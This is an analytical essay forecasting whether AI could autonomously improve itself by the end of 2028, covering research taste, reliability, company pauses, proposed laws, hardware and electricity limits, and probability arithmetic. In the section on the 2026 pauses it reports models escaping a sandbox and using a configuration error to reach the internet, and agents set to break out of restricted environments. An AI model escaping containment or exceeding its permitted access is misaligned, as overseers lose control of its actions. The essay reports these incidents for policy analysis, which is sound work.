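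Some evidence suggests that the human advantage is shrinking. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. One researcher thought he was better than AI at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would last. These are a few people's recollections, and when an idea emerged from a long conversation, it is hard to say whose it was.

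Unclear goals are difficult for a related reason. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes much of AI's recent progress to training on problems with answers a computer can check. The model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works well for code and mathematics, but there is no correct answer to check against when judging whether a research question is worth six months of work. Salvaggio therefore argues that progress on checkable problems does not necessarily carry over to the other abilities self-improvement requires.

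He may be underestimating how much AI research can be checked. Patel points out that a laboratory can find out whether a new method works by trying it. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human experts at research tasks with checkable results, including training a small language model more quickly. They also say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If Clark is right that most of it is routine engineering, mediocre taste might be enough for most of the work.

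Judgement might become trainable too. A reviewer that can tell good research from bad could provide the feedback needed to train it, and the AI reviewers in the Kirgis study consistently rejected two bad papers. But since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. A model trained to please a reviewer that rejects everything would learn nothing about research.

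Long projects also demand much more reliability than short ones. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complains that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. Even 99% might not be enough, since an agent that makes an unnoticed mistake in 1% of its steps has only about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step project without such a mistake.

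Many unnoticed mistakes would do no harm, and human researchers make them too. The important number is how often a serious mistake goes unnoticed until someone has built on it. OpenAI's staff report that work that looks finished can need substantial correction, but the main agents in the Kirgis study caught all five false results their subagents reported. Current systems seem better at checking facts than at noticing that a project is no longer worth continuing, which none of the three agents did in time.

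### What would show that the gap had closed

A larger shadow evaluation would be a good start, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models. The result would be more convincing if several groups of experts graded papers by agents and by people on the same questions, without knowing which were which. If the agents' papers did as well as the human ones across about 30 questions, it would be hard to argue that AI can't do open-ended research.

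A good researcher would still have chosen the question the agents started with. To test research taste separately, a laboratory could ask its senior researchers and its AI to rank 100 proposed experiments, then run a random sample of them and see whose ranking predicted the results better. This would use some computing time on experiments that nobody thought promising, but staff surveys can't show whose predictions are better.

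OpenAI could also give each new model the same set of old tasks from its records, with the unclear instructions left in, so that changes in what researchers delegate would not affect the trend. Naam's objection would be much weaker if models succeeded without help on at least 95% of tasks that take people several weeks.

The most direct test would be to let AI run a research programme for several months, choosing the questions and dividing up the chips, while a human team did the same with equal computing power. People could monitor the AI's programme for safety, provided they recorded each time they changed its direction. If the AI's programme produced the better model without such changes, the laboratory would have little need for human researchers. A company might reach that point without running the test, or run it and keep the result secret, so the lack of a public demonstration will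 not be strong evidence that AI still falls short of human researchers.

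## How would a pause or a shortage change the odds?

The pauses that AI companies took in 2026 lasted days or weeks, too short to have much effect on the chance of autonomous self-improvement by the end of 2028. A slowdown of a year or more would greatly reduce that chance, but it would probably require a law or a binding agreement among the leading companies, and neither exists yet. A shortage of chips or electricity could also slow progress, although companies would keep the chips they already have.

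### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

Many of the shortest forecasts, including those that Lifland and colleagues published in November, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so the chance all things considered is lower. Suppose self-improvement has a 60% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is

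0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

If the chance of a slowdown were 70%, the overall probability would be 32%. This correction only works for forecasts that assume no slowdown. Clark attached no condition to his 60%, so lowering it to allow for a slowdown might count the slowdown twice.

The calculation also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI is improving, but people are more likely to intervene when it is improving alarmingly fast. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, in 60 of which AI would automate its own research by the end of 2028 if nobody intervened. If slowdowns happen in 30 futures, all among those 60, and two-thirds of them prevent automation in time, automation still happens in 40 futures. The probability is then 40%, although slowdowns are no more likely or effective than before.

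The 20% depends on how long the slowdown lasts. On the wide lognormal curve used earlier (σ = 0.8), a 60% chance within two years implies a median wait of about 20 months. A slowdown would have to delay every possible arrival date by about 14 months to lower the 60% to 20%. The table shows the odds for shorter delays.

| Delay to every arrival date | Chance within two years if the delay is certain | Overall chance if the delay is 30% likely |
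|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 2 weeks | 59% | 60% |
| 2 months | 56% | 59% |
| 6 months | 46% | 56% |
| 12 months | 27% | 50% |
| 14 months | 20% | 48% |

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company halted some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed environment for running AI safely). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that reinforcement learning for models close to release stopped for two weeks and that the largest planned run was delayed until 28 August.

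In September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause lasted only as long as the repairs, so more such incidents would not necessarily add up to a long slowdown.

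Anthropic's delay is longer, at least six weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. The company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*). Losing those people might slow its capabilities research more than the later start does.

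Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. But in its October filing for the share sale, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so even this critic believes the company rescheduled something.

### Delaying a release does not delay research

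AI would improve itself inside a laboratory, so keeping a model from the public does little to prevent it. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, probably giving up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic lost customers because of the delay, but the model was helping its researchers throughout, and in April its staff were already reporting that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive.

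Delaying a release can leave more computing power for research. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its Astra model was using so much capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that delays releasing its newest model doesn't need chips to serve it to customers, but it also loses the revenue that would pay for more chips.

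Postponing a training run slows research more directly, but by less than the full length of the delay. Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods, so the January run may produce a better model than the November run would have. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts also failed to anticipate the acceleration METR found, so its estimates of a few days are not very reliable.

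Under its other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. The delay is longer for TED-AI, the later milestone, presumably because the company would have to wait again after each new model.

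Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend the wait. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. A two-month delay would lower the 60% in the table to 56%. The effect is small partly because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

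A waiting period also has a large exemption. Anthropic can use its new model immediately for alignment, safety and security work, and the company decides which work qualifies. For example, a method for making models follow instructions more reliably would be safety research, but it would also produce a better research assistant. Lifland prefers capping the computing power companies can use for AI research and development, which would limit both their experiments and the number of automated researchers they could run.

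A company that pauses alone may let a competitor build self-improving AI first. If Anthropic is four months ahead and delays its research by a year, the first self-improving AI might come only four months later than it otherwise would have, from a different company. A long delay therefore requires all the companies near the front to slow down.

### Could everyone be made to slow down?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees at the AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown.

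On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the table, a one-year delay would lower the chance of self-improvement within two years from 60% to 27%, and a two-year delay would rule it out.

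Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it.

But these companies have not agreed to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, but called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". An AI barely able to replace a laboratory's researchers might fall below such a limit. New models also kept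 coming out in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol.

Amodei now says only a law can ensure that all companies comply. Besides the waiting period, he proposes risk assessments before training, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. The thresholds could cause the longest delay, because a company that couldn't meet them would have to stop until it could. They could also cause no delay, if lawmakers set them at a level companies already meet.

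The US government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, ETV Bharat reports. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement limits how fast a company can improve its models, and by early December no federal law did either. States had taken the lead in regulating AI.

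The strictest proposal in Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they presented it in September. It would require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The suspension matters more than the ban for the two-year window because it would apply before anyone had built a superintelligence.

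Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, which may help such bills. But Trump can veto them until his term ends in January 2029, just after the window closes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A law that delayed self-improvement by a year would therefore need either his support or votes from many members of his party. A catastrophe might change their minds, but without one, the 30% in the worked example seems too high for a slowdown that causes a 14-month delay. A delay of a few weeks is much more likely, because Anthropic has already adopted a rule that could cause one.

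### Shortages of chips and electricity

METR tentatively found that Anthropic faced no significant bottleneck, but that finding extends only to November 2027, 13 months before the two-year window ends. Computing power is already scarce enough that OpenAI has turned away customers by closing sign-ups, though this doesn't show that its researchers are short of it.

A shortage would slow a laboratory less abruptly than a pause, because the chips it already owns would keep running. Cotra's figures give a rough idea of the effect. If better algorithms used to account for half to two thirds of progress and are responsible for all of the recent doubling, they now account for 75–83% of Anthropic's progress, and growth in training compute accounts for the rest. If that growth stopped, Anthropic would initially keep at least three quarters of its present pace. Losing a quarter of its pace for two years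 would set it back about six months, which lowers the 60% in the table to 46%. The loss would be larger if the shortage also limited computing power for experiments.

Memory is probably the supply most likely to run short before the end of 2028. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and a new memory factory usually takes years to build and bring to full output. Most of the memory available in 2027 and 2028 will therefore have to come from factories that already exist or are well under construction. The richest AI companies can outbid phone makers and smaller laboratories for it. Anthropic, for example, raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale. A shortage might thus delay the average AI company much more than the leading one, and it takes only one company to build a self-improving AI. Money would be less help in a war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced processors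 are made.

Data-centre construction could also cause delays within the two years. Large sites commonly take a year or more to build, so most of those opening in 2027 are already under construction. If one is late, the company can't easily replace it and would have to store its new chips or rent space elsewhere. A delay of a few months at one site would matter most to a laboratory that needed that site for its next big training run, and much less to one that could divide the work among several sites.

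A lack of electricity can delay a single site at any time, because a new grid connection may take years. Companies can avoid this delay by building their own gas generators or choosing another location, as long as their total demand is modest. Suppose five companies each use one gigawatt at the end of 2026 and double that every year. Together they would need 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, about 4% of average US electricity consumption, and 80 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about a sixth. A nationwide electricity shortage is therefore more likely to stop growth around 2030 than before the end of 2028.

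## Why are two years hard to rule out?

Autonomous AI self-improvement by the end of 2028 is hard to rule out because the obstacles are uncertain, engineers might get around them, and much of the evidence is inside a few companies. It is much easier to rule out that a country with no nuclear reactors will get most of its electricity from nuclear power by then. Reactors take many years to build, no discovery is likely to change that in two years, and nobody could build dozens of them in secret.

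The argument against ruling it out has four premises:

1. Anyone who rules it out needs strong grounds for believing in a specific obstacle.
2. They need to be confident that the obstacle will last until the end of 2028.
3. They need to be confident that outsiders would see it fall.
4. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can currently meet all these requirements.

If the premises are true, outsiders should not rule out autonomous AI self-improvement within two years, meaning they should give it at least a 5% chance. The threshold is a matter of choice, and an airline would ground a plane with a much smaller chance of crashing. Mowshowitz makes a similar claim about superintelligence, a more extreme event. He writes that anyone who doesn't give it an "importantly non-zero" chance in 2027 is making "a clear mistake".

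### Looking for an obstacle

A slow enough record of progress can justify ruling something out even without a specific obstacle, so the argument should not require one. For example, the 100 metres world record fell by less than half a second in the four decades to 2009, which is reason enough to doubt that a sprinter will run the distance in eight seconds by 2028. But progress in AI has not been slow. Of the 12 dates calculated earlier from METR's time horizon, eight fall before the end of 2028.

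A sceptic who wants to rule out autonomous self-improvement within two years will therefore probably need to identify an obstacle. Patel (2025) proposed one such obstacle in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that AI models could not learn on the job as people do. Laboratories were paying experts to teach models skills such as browsing the web and using Excel, which he said would be pointless if the laboratories expected models to pick up such skills by themselves soon. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for decades without success.

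Eleven months later, Patel thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers might be only months away. The obstacle remained, as Naam still listed learning reliably from experience among the things that the most powerful models struggle with in September 2026. Patel now based his argument on AI's persistence, its wide knowledge and how quickly a laboratory can test an idea. He may have been right that models have this weakness but wrong that it would hold up AI research.

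Naam is mostly sceptical of a runaway loop, which is a different event from autonomous self-improvement. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from AI that makes researchers more productive to a runaway loop. He has seen real progress on the first two and no clear evidence of the other three. However, his calculation that the feedback loop is too weak is evidence only against the runaway loop.

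The best-supported obstacle is research judgement, which AI agents lacked when they tried to answer two unpublished research questions. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could have replaced researchers in mid-2026, but it may no longer apply in 2028 if judgement improves fast enough. The evidence on how fast judgement is improving is mainly a few researchers' recollections.

### Would it last, and would anyone notice?

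In 2025 Second Thoughts argued that METR's first study of time horizons was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. At the time, METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. By November 2026 its estimate had fallen to 3.6 months, so the same kind of evidence now supports some of those forecasts.

Some obstacles have lasted, such as on-the-job learning, which has been a problem for years, and others may get worse. Scott Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028, which could slow progress more than he allows for if better algorithms depend heavily on compute. So it is reasonable to expect at least one obstacle to last two years, but it is harder to be 95% sure of it when a well-informed observer such as Patel changed his mind in less than a year.

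Outsiders were also slow to notice the latest acceleration. In May 2026, Todd reviewed the public evidence and concluded that it was "too early to tell" whether an acceleration had begun. METR later found that Anthropic's acceleration had started around October 2025, seven months before he wrote. Much of the later evidence for it came from unreleased models.

Access has improved since then. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. OpenAI has begun to publish regular figures. Both companies do this voluntarily and could stop. Even so, outsiders would probably learn of a breakthrough some months late. If an AI became able to replace the researchers at its laboratory in the summer of 2028, the public might not know until the two-year window had closed.

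It matters whether forecasters can see the obstacle weakening, because nobody has proof that it will last until 2029, and it might already be weaker inside a laboratory than it looks from outside. With such proof, a forecaster could give a low probability today and stop watching.

### Two models and one forecast

Forecasters who are unsure how AI progress works can give some weight to more than one model. Suppose a fast model gives self-improvement a 70% chance by the end of 2028 and a slow one gives it 2%. If *w* is the probability that the fast model is the right one, the combined chance is

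*w* × 70% + (1 − *w*) × 2%

This stays below 5% only if *w* is below about 4.4%. The slow model in this example isn't extreme. On the wide lognormal curve used earlier (σ = 0.8), a 2% chance within two years implies a median about ten years away, in 2037.

The table also shows what happens if the fast model gives a lower probability.

| Weight on the fast model | Fast model gives 70% | Fast model gives 40% | Fast model gives 20% |
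|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 19% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 36% | 21% | 11% |
| Highest weight that keeps the total below 5% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 16.7% |

To justify giving the fast model a weight as low as 4.4%, a forecaster who starts by thinking the two models equally likely would need evidence about 22 times as likely under the slow model as under the fast one. If an AI-written paper has a 10% chance of satisfying an expert under the slow model and a 40% chance under the fast model, each rejection is 1.5 times as likely under the slow model (90% against 60%). The two rejections in the 2026 experiment are together 2.25 times as likely under the slow model. Reaching 22 would take eight rejections in a row, all of papers written by agents using current models.

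The fast model would also deserve much less weight if several new generations of models brought no improvement on a fixed set of real research tasks, or if METR withdrew its finding about Anthropic. For now, that finding supports the fast model, but how strongly depends on how much one trusts the estimate.

A single result can also raise a very low weight substantially. Someone who gives the fast model a weight of 4% has a combined probability of 4.7%. If they then see a result five times as likely under the fast model as under the slow one, the weight rises to 17% and the combined probability to 14%. To keep ruling out the two-year window, they would have to expect no such result during it.

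### Is 70% defensible?

On the wide curve, a 70% chance by the end of 2028 implies a median in spring 2028, which is later than some forecasters expect. Lifland and colleagues say a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 if nobody slows AI down. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's record of how much research its AI leads and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. So 70% is a fair summary of what the more bullish forecasters believe.

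It is weaker as an estimate of what will happen, because it makes no allowance for a slowdown and much of the evidence comes from one company. A fast model could reasonably use a 40% chance instead, and a forecaster could then put up to 8% of the weight on that model and still rule out the two-year window. At 20%, ruling it out is fairly easy to defend, but a model with a chance that low is no longer very fast.

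*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. In its model, progress speeds up if *r*, a measure of the returns to research, is above 1. Past data from three areas of AI research give a central estimate of about 1.2 to 1.9, according to 董's article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If AI research were fully automated and returns stayed in that range, AI could be progressing ten times as fast within about a year and a half, making a year's progress in about five weeks.

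This calculation assumes AI research is already fully automated, so it can't show how likely full automation is by 2028. The paper says only that some experts think this could happen within the next few years. It also acknowledges that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports.

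### What hidden evidence does to an estimate

Hidden evidence could move an outsider's forecast in either direction. Suppose someone gives self-improvement a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and thinks that reading Anthropic's redacted pages would be equally likely to raise this to 45% or lower it to 15%. The average is still 30%, so knowing that the pages exist is no reason to change the forecast. But someone who had read them could reasonably hold either number.

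This is a problem for anyone who wants to rule out autonomous self-improvement within two years. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 4% chance, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the redacted pages would raise that estimate to 25%. To be consistent, they must expect the pages to lower it to about 1.7%, on average, in the other nine cases. They can't avoid this by declining to guess what the pages contain, because the 4% already depends on a guess.

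There are reasons to think the unpublished evidence supports a fast model. METR saw this evidence and found it more informative than what METR could publish. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. For Anthropic's February report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists private material, including results from the company's internal monitoring for signs of faster research. Outsiders have known for some time that the companies track this and publish only part of what they find.

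But hidden evidence can also include failures. A company announces its successful models and seldom describes the training runs that went wrong or the automated projects it gave up. METR could also have misread the private data. According to Mother Jones, one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the investigation and declined it, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. OpenAI's progress may have accelerated less than Anthropic's, or Anthropic's may have accelerated less than METR thinks.

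### Four objections

"It can't be ruled out" is true of events with a 2% chance and a 50% chance alike, if the threshold for ruling something out is well below 5%. Anyone who wants to alarm people can therefore say it about almost anything. Mowshowitz's "importantly non-zero" has the same weakness, since it doesn't specify how high a probability counts as important. The argument that two years can't be ruled out shows at most that outsiders lack good grounds for a very low probability. A forecaster who wants to defend 30% or 60% needs other evidence.

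Critics also object that ignorance isn't evidence. Marcus points out that nobody knows whether the curves on METR's charts will keep rising, and someone who doesn't know whether a trend will continue has learned nothing about 2028. Naam wants people to stop being "AI theorists" and become "AI empiricists", who start from how AI performs in real research. On this view, people who predict something unprecedented have to show that it is coming, and sceptics don't have to prove that an obstacle exists.

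That objection is weakened by the other evidence for 2028, which includes a measured acceleration and a rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can do. Greater uncertainty also affects the forecast, but it doesn't always make the event more likely. In the lognormal curves behind the two models, doubling the spread from σ = 0.8 to σ = 1.6 raises the slow model's probability from 2% to 15% but lowers the fast model's from 70% to 60%. A forecaster who knows less should be less sure of both a quick arrival and a long wait. Alexander, for example, keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

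Another reason for doubt is that many technologies stall after automating most of a job. Google began working on driverless cars in 2009, and its cars could soon handle ordinary traffic. But the public could not hail one without a safety driver until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix, because most of the development time went into handling rare, strange situations. Alexander suggests two reasons AI research might stall in the same way. Improvement could be harder near the top of the human range, where there is less training data, or AI's present faults could be hiding a deeper one that engineers will see only after fixing the rest.

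The comparison with cars is imperfect. A car has to be safe on nearly every journey, while a laboratory can throw away a bad experiment and run another. AI research also takes place almost entirely on computers, where code runs immediately and many results come back quickly, as 董 notes. And AI hasn't always stalled near the level of the best humans. In chess and Go, it went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years, according to Alexander. But games have a clear winner and research often doesn't, so cars may still be the better guide to the last and most open-ended part of a researcher's job. The car comparison is therefore a good reason to give the slow model a lot of weight, but not 96%, because nobody knows how often a technology stalls when it is also helping to develop itself.

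The forecasters might all be making the same mistake. Witkin thinks flawed research easily wins experts' approval if it lends "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative", and he considers METR's graph an example. The forecasters are also a small, connected group. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, Alexander said he was helping the AI Futures Project with its blog, including a post on what METR's trend meant. The paper with 22 authors takes its main evidence of automation from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its authors include Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, though they signed in a personal capacity.

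Suppose a forecaster gives the fast model a 4% weight, then hears five experts endorse it, and thinks each independent endorsement should double the odds. Five independent endorsements would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the weight to 57%. If all five experts are repeating a single report, the odds only double, and the weight rises to about 8%. Shared errors can therefore remove most of the case for a high probability, but they may not be enough to justify a forecast below 5%. If the fast model gives a 70% chance of autonomous self-improvement within two years, an 8% weight on it is enough to put the overall forecast above 5%.

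Shared errors can also go in either direction. In 2026, many of the same forecasters underestimated the acceleration that METR reported. Some of the best-known sceptics outside the circle don't claim certainty either. Naam ends his estimate of the feedback loop with "I could be wrong". Noah Smith, who published the estimate on his blog, calls himself agnostic because Naam's case also depends on many assumptions.

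### From a probability to a plan

Smith doubts that the debate matters much in practice. He expects AI in 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. That may be a good reason to prepare for powerful AI in general, but it doesn't settle what governments and companies should do in the next two years.

How much preparation a probability warrants depends on the cost of preparing and on the harm it would prevent. If a measure costs *C*, and would prevent a fraction *f* of a loss *L* that would follow the event, it is worth taking when the probability is above

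*C* / (*f* × *L*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss would be $1 trillion if AI research automated itself before anyone had prepared. A reporting rule that costs $1 billion and prevents a tenth of the loss is worth having if the probability of such automation is above 1%. A slowdown that costs $200 billion and prevents half of the loss is worth having only if the probability is above 40%. So someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% can agree on the reporting rule and disagree about the slowdown.

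The formula gives strange results when the possible loss is human extinction. If *L* is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies almost any measure, including contradictory ones such as a pause and a race against an authoritarian state. In such cases people have to ask how likely the measure is to work and whether it could make things worse. Alexander, for example, gives only a 15% chance that negotiations with China would produce a well-designed pause if the United States wanted one. But negotiating would sacrifice far less than pausing, so even a low chance of success might justify trying.

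The 22-author paper proposes auditors inside the companies and compulsory reporting of how much research AI does, how fast models improve and where AI takes part in important research decisions. Auditing and reporting would be useful even if self-improvement had only a 2% chance by 2028. The paper also proposes limits on how fast capabilities may grow, which would cost far more if the fast model is wrong. OpenAI supports compulsory reporting and says that its own reports don't mean it intends to pursue full self-improvement. It already collects much of the data, so a reporting rule would cost it less than it would cost some competitors.

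Information is especially valuable when the estimates are this far apart. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants Congress to ask for METR's full report. If legislators could read the redacted pages in private, they would have a better basis for deciding on more burdensome measures, and Anthropic would not have to give its competitors a roadmap.

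Waiting for certainty leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a reporting law needs 15 months to pass and take effect. If Congress starts in January 2027, the law applies from April 2028. If it waits a year for better evidence, the law applies from April 2029, after the two-year window has closed. Preparations triggered only by full automation could also come too late. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised the company for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

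Mowshowitz writes that plans should work whether the crucial events come by 2027 or later. A reporting rule meets this standard because it would be as useful in 2035 as in 2027. A company that spent its entire safety budget on an emergency in 2027 would not, because it would have nothing left if those events came later.
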